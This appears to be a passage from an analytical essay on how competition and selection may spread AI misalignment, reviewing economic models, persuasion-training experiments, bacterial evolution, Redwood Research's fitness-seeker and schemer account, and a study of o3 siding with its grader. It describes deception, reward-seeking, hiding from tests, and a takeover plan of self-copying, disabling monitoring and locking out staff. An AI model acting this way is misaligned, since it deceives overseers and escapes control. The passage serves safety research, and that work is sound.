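Now a copying error produces a machine that makes 1.1 copies of itself and only 0.9 units of goods. If buyers can't tell its copies from the other machines, firms give them the same amount of electricity, and their number grows by 10 per cent a round, reaching a million after about 145 rounds. Further errors in the same direction spread in the same way. The process can stop only when there are three million machines with a third of a unit of electricity each. Each machine then makes exactly one copy of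 itself and no goods for people.

Ely and Szentes prove that the worst possible outcome for people is the only stable equilibrium when nobody can see what a machine's software does. This outcome comes from small errors and the spread of machines that copy themselves more, even though no machine in the model plans or searches for anything.

Full transparency can prevent this, because each kind of machine can then have its own price. Suppose buyers pay nothing for copies of a machine with *h* above 1. A firm that runs the faulty machine at full power sells 0.9 units of goods but pays 1 for electricity, so it leaves the machine unplugged to avoid the loss. Transparency makes such prices possible but doesn't guarantee them. Ely and Szentes show that the efficient economy can also have the same price for every machine, and then faulty machines still take over even though everyone can read their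 software.

Their main result concerns the case in between, in which buyers see a noisy measurement of how many copies a machine made. The measurement is off by at most *a* in either direction, so a reading above 1 + *a* exposes a fault. Suppose firms destroy all the copies made by any machine they catch. A faulty machine's descendants still multiply each round by

*h* × the chance that the reading looks normal.

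The next table assumes that readings are off by at most 0.1, and that errors become steadily rarer towards that limit.

| Copies made per round | Chance of being caught | Growth of the faulty line per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.005% | +0.1% |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | −8% |
| 1.1 | 50% | −45% |

A fault a tenth as large brings a tenth of the advantage but only a hundredth of the risk of being caught. Some faults are therefore small enough to spread no matter how accurate the measurement is, which makes the efficient economy unstable.

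The theorem doesn't establish how fast this happens. In the example, the fastest-spreading fault doubles in about 140 rounds. With readings ten times as accurate, doubling would take about 14,000 rounds, giving people plenty of time to notice that they were getting fewer goods.

The result also depends on the shape of the noise. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that makes 1.01 copies would be caught 5 per cent of the time, and its line would shrink by about 4 per cent a round. With the original noise, buyers could achieve something similar by scrapping the copies of the 5 per cent of machines with the highest readings. The faulty line would then fall about 3 per cent behind the efficient machines each round, but this would waste many good machines. Buyers in the model never do it, because they take every machine with a normal reading to be efficient.

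The most important assumption is that machines install their own software on their copies. If firms wiped each new machine and installed an approved program, faults would not accumulate. Firms would not have to understand the program, since a computer can check in seconds whether two files are identical. Developers can't use that check when they train a new model, because there is no approved original to compare it with. Ely and Szentes give the use of AI in training AI as a present-day example of their process. A new model can pick up behaviors from an old one's outputs, but people still decide which model to release.

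### When the providers' biases cancel out

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether a user can do well with several AI providers when none shares her interests, and they reach a much more hopeful conclusion.

In their example, a doctor consults AI systems whose objectives include patients' recovery but also favour particular companies' drugs. Suppose there are three companies, and each one's system scores a drug by the patient's health if the doctor prescribes it, plus a bonus of 0.3 if that company makes it. Whichever of the three drugs she chooses, the average of the three scores is the patient's health plus 0.1. The biases cancel out, so the average ranks the drugs exactly as she would.

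The general condition is that some weighted average of the providers' interests, after adding or subtracting a constant, never differs from the user's own by more than ε. All interests are on a scale from 0 to 1. In the version with the fewest further assumptions, each provider commits to an assistant, and the user works out which one would serve her best and uses only that one. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, she does at most 2ε worse than with an assistant that fully shares her interests. The argument is short:

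1. Suppose she does worse than that. Any provider could then offer the ideal assistant, and she would switch to it.
2. In an equilibrium, no provider gains by changing what it offers. Each one must therefore like the present outcome at least as much as the outcome with the ideal assistant.
3. The same must be true of any weighted average of the providers.
4. But one such average stays within ε of her own interests, so the present outcome can be at most 2ε worse for her, which contradicts the first step.

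The guarantee weakens in the doctor's case if the best treatment is sometimes no drug, because the average of the three systems still favours prescribing something. The smallest possible ε is then 0.05, and the patient may lose up to 0.1. Adding drug companies reduces the loss only if the new ones don't strengthen the shared preference for drugs. Similarly, if every assistant's maker gains when users come back, as OpenAI apparently did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, competition among the makers won't cancel that interest.

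Collina and colleagues tested the condition in several ways. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate 1,000 ethical scenarios as an ordinary person would, and treated its ratings as the user's. They then reworded the prompt to create 100 imperfect versions of that person. The best weighted mix of the 100 had a squared error 52 per cent lower than the best single version. When they compared simulated film fans with real people's average ratings, the best mix reduced the squared error by about 75 per cent, but a simple average did worse than the best single fan. On opinion surveys, mixtures of nine language models matched individual people's answers better than any single model did.

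These results show that mixing can help, but they don't establish the theorem's condition. The theorem requires a limit on the largest error, and the experiments measured average squared error. A 52 per cent reduction in squared error also lowers the typical error by only about 31 per cent. The differences between rewordings of one prompt may also help mixing more than the differences between companies with similar business models.

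Collina and colleagues also calculated equilibria for markets of up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better. In most cases, adding a second provider improved her outcome a lot. In a few cases, she got exactly the guaranteed minimum, so the guarantee can't be made stronger in general.

The theorem assumes that the user can predict how well each assistant will serve her, which is difficult if an assistant is good at seeming helpful. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that real users and providers may not be able to do the calculations the model requires. The providers in their model also care only about what the user ends up doing, and earn nothing extra for being the one she chooses. That assumption may fit a drug company, which profits from a prescription regardless of whose software suggested it, but a company that relies on subscriptions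 also has an incentive to be chosen.

The first step of the proof assumes that any provider could offer the ideal assistant if it wanted to. This is the most important assumption for the bounded-search objection. Competition in this model gives providers a reason to serve the user, but it doesn't help them find out how. If nobody knows how to build such an assistant, the proof gives no reason to expect that the market will discover it.

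The theorem also assumes a fixed set of providers. In the model by Ely and Szentes, machines that make slightly too few copies disappear, so they can't balance those that make slightly too many. If one kind of bias is profitable, a real market may likewise lose the providers whose opposite biases would have protected users.

### Winning over a simulated audience

Competition can also change what each company trains its models to do. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to be truthful. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them and explained why. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred.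 In a second version, the model also learned to predict these explanations.

With this second method, the trained models won between 50.5 and 57.5 per cent of contests against their untrained versions. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content.

| Task | Harmful content | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | False or misleading claims | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
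| Elections | Disinformation | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Elections | Populist rhetoric | 26.7%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Social media | Disinformation | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |
| Social media | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% |

In one pitch, a trained model wrote that a watch case was silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing in Pakistan, it gave the death toll as 80, but the news article reported at least 78.

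Nine of the ten rates rose, but some of the increases were tiny. Each model wrote about 1,024 test messages per task, so Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased from about nine to thirteen, which could easily be chance. Its social media disinformation increased from about 17 posts to 49, which is much less likely to be chance. Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter on the same task, even though its posts became more popular.

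The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The election figures come from different models as well as different methods. Only the social media figures, a gain of 7.5 points alongside 188.6 per cent more disinformation, describe a single trained model.

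El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of by life stories. The models again became more persuasive, and populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims increased on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So the harm depends on the audience, and training for popularity won't increase lying if the audience doesn't respond to it.

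The persuasion seems to work on real people. El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, and the participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent. But the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. A real customer who discovers that the silicone case is plastic can return it, write a bad review or complain to a regulator. El and Zou note that real users might punish false claims and so reduce the problem.

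"Moloch" in the title refers to an essay about competition that leaves everyone worse off, but the experiment contains less competition than the name suggests. During training, each model's drafts were compared only with one another. No company lost market share or went bankrupt, and a monopolist that wanted to sell more watch cases could have trained the same model. The experiment shows how training towards a proxy can increase deception. Rivalry may give companies a stronger reason to train this way, but El and Zou didn't test that.

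Companies can also limit such training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job because it involved election content. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media.

### Wild animals or livestock?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, thinks that competition will eventually produce AI systems that put themselves first. Boudry and Friederich set out his argument and reply to it in *The Selfish Machine*. Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit them. He argues that AI systems will meet all three, and that natural selection usually favours selfish creatures. He thinks companies and governments that want to beat their rivals will hand over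 more and more decisions to the most effective agents, which he expects to be "deceptive" and "power-seeking" and to "follow weak moral constraints".

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that farm animals and pets meet them too. Dogs vary, they inherit their temperament, and breeders decide which of them have puppies. Many breeds became gentle and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. They argue that Hendrycks begins with a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only when nobody guides the selection. So far, people decide which AI systems to build, copy and withdraw, and they will presumably reject those that seem selfish or deceitful.

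They also doubt that competition must override those decisions. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and partly because of regulation. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, although early critics expected competition to weaken its standards.

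The airline example works because everyone hears about a crash and investigators can trace its cause. A user whose assistant always agrees with her may never find out that its advice is slightly worse. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and nobody fully understands how it works, but they reply that breeders also managed without understanding genetics. However, a breeder can judge a dog only by the behaviour he sees and cares about. People who bred dogs for flat faces got dogs that struggle to breathe, so selection can do harm without producing selfishness. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that a domesticated system is not necessarily safe, since an army might breed AI systems to kill.

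The two sides therefore disagree less than it first appears. Boudry and Friederich have a good case that selection by people need not produce AI systems that seek power for themselves. Their case that it need not produce other extreme results is weaker, because selection by people pushes just as hard towards whatever the selectors measure.

They also consider a system that hides its selfishness from its developers. They say natural selection could produce such a system only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last and the developers didn't notice and react, and they know of no convincing reason to expect this. The model by Ely and Szentes provides a possible reason. Small faults spread in that model because the buyers' measurements seldom catch them, but this depends on the machines being able to install their own software on their copies.

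Boudry and Friederich distinguish domesticated animals from feral ones by whether humans control their reproduction, and they accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that escape such control. If those systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money, selection could well favour the ones that resist being switched off. Very intelligent systems might instead plan their own development, and Boudry and Friederich doubt that such systems would leave it to blind selection. Even then, people would no longer choose which traits to select for.

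## Which harmful solutions can selection across deployments reach?

Customer choice, A/B tests and markets select AI systems by their past results. They can favour a version because it has kept users or made money, but not because of a success it has never had. This limits the kinds of harm that such selection can spread.

### Harms that pay in small steps

Suppose a harmful behaviour takes six changes to an assistant, and each new version has a one in ten chance of containing the next change needed. If every change raises the score by itself, the company keeps each one as it appears and has all six after about 60 versions. If the changes raise the score only when all six arrive together, getting them takes about a million versions. At 92 changes a month, the rate counted for Claude Code, 60 versions take about three weeks and a million take about 900 years.

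The behaviour also has to recur often. In an A/B test with 160,000 users in each group, a behaviour that affects one user in a million will be absent from about 85 per cent of groups. Such a test can't select for or against the behaviour, so a version that wins for other reasons can still cause a rare disaster.

Finally, the behaviour has to raise the proxy before the test ends, while the damage comes later or falls on people whose reactions nobody measures. For example, a two-week test includes the extra messages from someone who stays up all night talking to an assistant, but it ends before she loses her job as a result.

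| Harmful solution | Can selection by results spread it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering users a little more with each update | Yes | Every step wins approval in millions of conversations |
| Helping customers flood a public office with complaints | Yes | The customers gain, and other people wait longer |
| Defrauding one user in a million | Hardly | Most tests contain no case of it |
| A break-in that needs five tricks at once | Hardly | Four tricks gain nothing |
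| Taking permanent control of the developer's computers | No | There is no earlier success to select, and no next round after it |

### Bacteria on a giant plate

An experiment with bacteria shows how much the small steps matter. Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, filmed bacteria evolving antibiotic resistance in a dish 120 cm long and 60 cm wide. The dish held bands of agar, a nutrient jelly, under a softer layer in which bacteria can swim. The outer bands contained no antibiotic. The next bands inward contained 3 times the amount of trimethoprim that stops ordinary bacteria from growing, or 20 times that amount for ciprofloxacin. From there the dose rose tenfold with each band towards the middle, reaching 3,000 times for trimethoprim and 20,000 times for ciprofloxacin.

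The *E. coli* used up the nutrients around them and spread until they met a dose at which they couldn't grow. Eventually a mutant appeared that could, and its descendants spread across the next band until a higher dose stopped them. The bacteria took 10 days to adapt to the strongest dose of trimethoprim and 12 days to adapt to that of ciprofloxacin. By then they could withstand about 10,000 times as much trimethoprim, or 100,000 times as much ciprofloxacin, as their ancestors. *E. coli* on a similar plate with ampicillin became more than 400 times as resistant within 9 days, according to *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance*.

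Baym and colleagues also built plates on which drug-free agar lay directly beside a very high dose (3,000 times the usual limit for trimethoprim and 2,000 for ciprofloxacin). The bacteria never adapted to the high dose. Partly resistant mutants appeared where some of the drug had seeped across the boundary, but their descendants got no further. With one intermediate band, the bacteria could reach the highest dose, although a band that was too strong held them back.

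Each band of antibiotic works like a rule that forbids whatever succeeded in the previous band, and the mutant that takes over is like the nearest unblocked strategy. An AI that gives people cocaine once heroin is forbidden may have reasoned its way to the switch, but bacteria get past each band through mutation and selection, without looking for a way around it.

The best solution in the population didn't always spread. In the ciprofloxacin experiment, some mutants behind the advancing front were more resistant than the bacteria leading it, but their neighbours had hemmed them in. Baym and colleagues moved three of these mutants ahead of the front, where they grew at doses that the leading bacteria couldn't survive.

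### Where the comparison fails

Bacterial mutations are random, so a large jump needs several lucky ones at once. A programmer or a language model can make many connected changes on purpose, and a missing intermediate step may not stop them. Companies also copy one another, so a good idea can spread beyond the small firm that had it. Bacteria can swap genes too, which plays a major role in spreading resistance in nature, but *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli*, a later study on a smaller plate, left such exchanges out. For both reasons, selection among AI systems could reach further than we would expect from the plate.

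A bacterium on the plate has to actually resist the drug, whereas an AI system only has to score well, which may be easier than being good. On the other hand, a company tries far fewer variants than there are bacteria on a plate. Developers also change the rules when they see something they dislike, while Baym and colleagues did not change the doses once the bacteria began to spread.

### A plan that has to work the first time

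A defender of the bounded-search objection can accept that selection spreads flattery and still argue that the limit on each agent's search protects against one-off plans. Suppose an AI agent could take over its developer's computers by copying itself to an outside server, disabling the monitoring and locking out the staff. Completing only the first two steps would probably get it caught. No user, test or market has rewarded the whole plan, because it has never been carried out. Evolution lacks foresight, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) note in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Some agent therefore has to work out the plan in advance, including how the staff will react, so a limit on how far that agent can reason is a real protection.

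Runs that leave notes can continue one another's work, as with the lock, so the reasoning doesn't have to fit into one run. A selector can also score written plans before anyone carries them out, so the best of a million drafts may be a plan that nobody has tried. But one of the runs still has to write that plan, and the scorer has to recognise that it would work. If it can, the scorer does much of the looking ahead, so its limits matter as well as the agent's.

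The reply is right about where a one-off plan has to come from, but it treats each agent's depth of search as fixed. Customers pay for agents that complete long tasks, so competition favours agents that plan well. Natural selection produced people who could plan a Moon landing, although landing on the Moon had never helped their ancestors survive or reproduce. Similarly, even if no one ever compares agents on takeovers, selecting them for repairing databases and managing projects could produce one able to plan a takeover.

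### AI systems that aim to be selected

An agent able to plan a takeover also needs a reason to attempt one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests how selection might supply the reason. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, bases its account on what it calls the behavioral selection model, which can be put in five steps:

1. An AI's motivations affect how it acts in training and in tests.
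2. Training reinforces actions that earn a high reward, and the developer deploys a model whose results it likes.
3. A motivation therefore influences the deployed AI to the extent that the actions it caused helped it through this selection.
4. This gives a chain of causes, which runs from actions to reward, from reward to influence in deployment, and from there to whatever the AI does with that influence.
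5. Motivations differ in which part of the chain they aim at.

Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads directly to selection, such as reward. Schemers want to be selected only as a means to something else, such as long-term power. The remaining family is what Redwood calls kludges, collections of narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behaviour. A coding agent of this kind might like tidy code, dislike error messages and want to please the user.

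All three can behave almost identically in training, so selection by behaviour can't separate them. Redwood argues that a single goal that applies everywhere has an advantage, because training reinforces it in every task. Schemers have such a goal too, but they also need to keep in mind why they are seeking selection. Training never uses this extra reasoning, so the reasoning might fade, leaving a fitness-seeker.

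This is an argument, and Redwood Research says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. Their advantage over kludges may also be small. A fitness-seeker wants a high score, but it still has to learn what scores well in programming, medicine and law, and in doing so it may learn nearly as much as a kludge.

Fitness-seekers can differ in how they would use an opportunity for a one-off plan, depending on what they want. One kind wants a high reward for its current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. A single small task is too short an episode for a takeover, but if the agent regards months of deployment as one episode, a takeover might be the surest way to a high reward. Another kind cares only about the reward that follows from a single action, which leaves even less room for a long plan. A third, the influence-seeker, wants to be the system that the developer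 deploys and will give up reward for this.

Redwood proposes an "honest test" to tell some of these apart, in which developers sincerely offer the AI full control of its own training in a sealed environment. An AI that wants reward now should set its reward to the maximum, even if the developers will then refuse to deploy it, while an influence-seeker should decline. The test works only if the AI believes the offer, and training against bad results could teach it not to believe such offers.

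Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which describes its analysis as inherently speculative, suggests that one instance might adopt an ambitious goal during deployment and spread it to others through shared memory files or messages. The goal might need to arise only once, so even a tiny chance per run could matter across millions of runs. That instance would still have to get the others to adopt the goal, and developers can make this harder by restricting what agents can pass to one another.

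### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested one part of this account, whether training makes a model act on its beliefs about its grader (the automated process that scores its answers). The study, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

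An ordinary test can't distinguish a model that wants to please the grader from one that wants to do what its developers intend, because both behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

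| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader favoured finishing | Broke the promise when the grader favoured honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference is more informative than the separate rates, because the documents may have made all the copies more honest just by mentioning honesty so often. On harmless matters of coding style, such as the choice of quotation marks, late versions also sided with the grader more than early ones on average, but the strength of the trend varied between tests.

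Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a different party (the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. A simpler method that taught the models only one party's preference had failed, because the models assumed that the other parties shared it. The final method also gave a plausible result for an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The model's behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 points before it was trained to cheat on tests and 86 points afterwards.

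These results are good evidence that training can make a model side with its grader against its developers. They don't show that the model wants to be deployed or would hide its motives. The method also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else. The experiment didn't involve selection by users or markets, and versions without safety training may behave differently from the models people use.

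### Harmful beliefs that score well

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, also treats alignment testing as selection, but doesn't assume that any AI aims to be selected. In the simulation, a model is a set of beliefs. Each belief has one number for its effect on the model's alignment test score and another for its true value to the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the score but does harm. Models with higher scores have more descendants, which inherit their beliefs.

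The outcome depends mostly on ρ, the correlation between the two numbers. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, the share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

The share is 25 per cent when the test gives no information about true value (ρ = 0), 10 per cent when ρ = 0.8, and zero when the two match perfectly. In the simplest simulations, selection raised the average share to about 35 per cent with an uninformative test and left it at zero with a perfect one.

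A later version drew beliefs from three groups, one of them mostly deceptive, and allowed mutation, the random replacement of some inherited beliefs. Under strong selection, this raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. The models' true value was slightly negative and became a little worse as selection grew stronger.

Eicher then tried several defences. Making the evaluator gradually better at recognising true value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores. On its own, changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value. Combining both changes with mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value without a significant loss in scores. Eicher concludes that no single measure is enough. The figures fit that conclusion but don't show that all three measures are necessary, because the study didn't test them in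 pairs.

The simulation, which used no real AI systems, tests whether the conclusions follow from the assumptions, one of which is that many deceptive beliefs are available from the start. It supports the claim that harmful traits can spread without a planner, as in Ely and Szentes's economy of machines. It doesn't support the further claim that selection produces agents capable of a one-off plan, because the simulated beliefs affect scores but involve no reasoning.

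### How fixes redirect the search

People who notice a harmful result can change the rules, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. A fix that removes every version of the behaviour narrows the options, but one that leaves a close substitute may only redirect the search.

Lehman and colleagues describe a case in which two fixes redirected the search before a third worked. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. To stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, he tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. The organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when given the test's inputs, so they passed.

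Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing. For his third fix, Ofria tracked copying rates along each family line in the normal environment and deleted any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. That worked, presumably because organisms no longer had a separate test to pass.

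None of these organisms could plan, so hiding from a test doesn't require an agent that intends to hide. But the story can't show how often fixes go wrong, because Lehman and colleagues chose their collection from 90 submissions about surprising results, and many fixes that worked at once presumably went unreported.

Redwood Research expects a similar pattern with fitness-seekers. AI systems that grab reward openly are fairly easy to notice, and if developers keep training against what they notice, the systems that remain may be influence-seekers or schemers, which have a reason to stay hidden. A developer under competitive pressure then has three bad options: deploy a visibly misaligned model, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind. More hopefully, Redwood also thinks early misbehaviour could provide the evidence needed to justify a pause or safer but more expensive methods.

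Suppose 90 of 100 harmful variants are easy to notice and the other 10 are hard to notice. If a developer's checks remove 95 per cent of the easily noticed variants and 10 per cent of the others, an average of 4.5 easily noticed and 9 hard-to-notice variants remain. The total falls from 100 to about 14, but the hard-to-notice share rises from a tenth to two thirds. The checks are well worth having unless the hard-to-notice variants are much more dangerous than the others, or the next round of selection starts from them.

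Like selection by results, defenders who wait for a failure before fixing it can't learn from a takeover that leaves them unable to respond. They have to look for takeover plans beforehand, for example by giving agents a chance to misbehave in a sealed environment. But an agent seeking influence would behave well if it recognised the test, much as Ofria's organisms stopped copying themselves when they recognised theirs.
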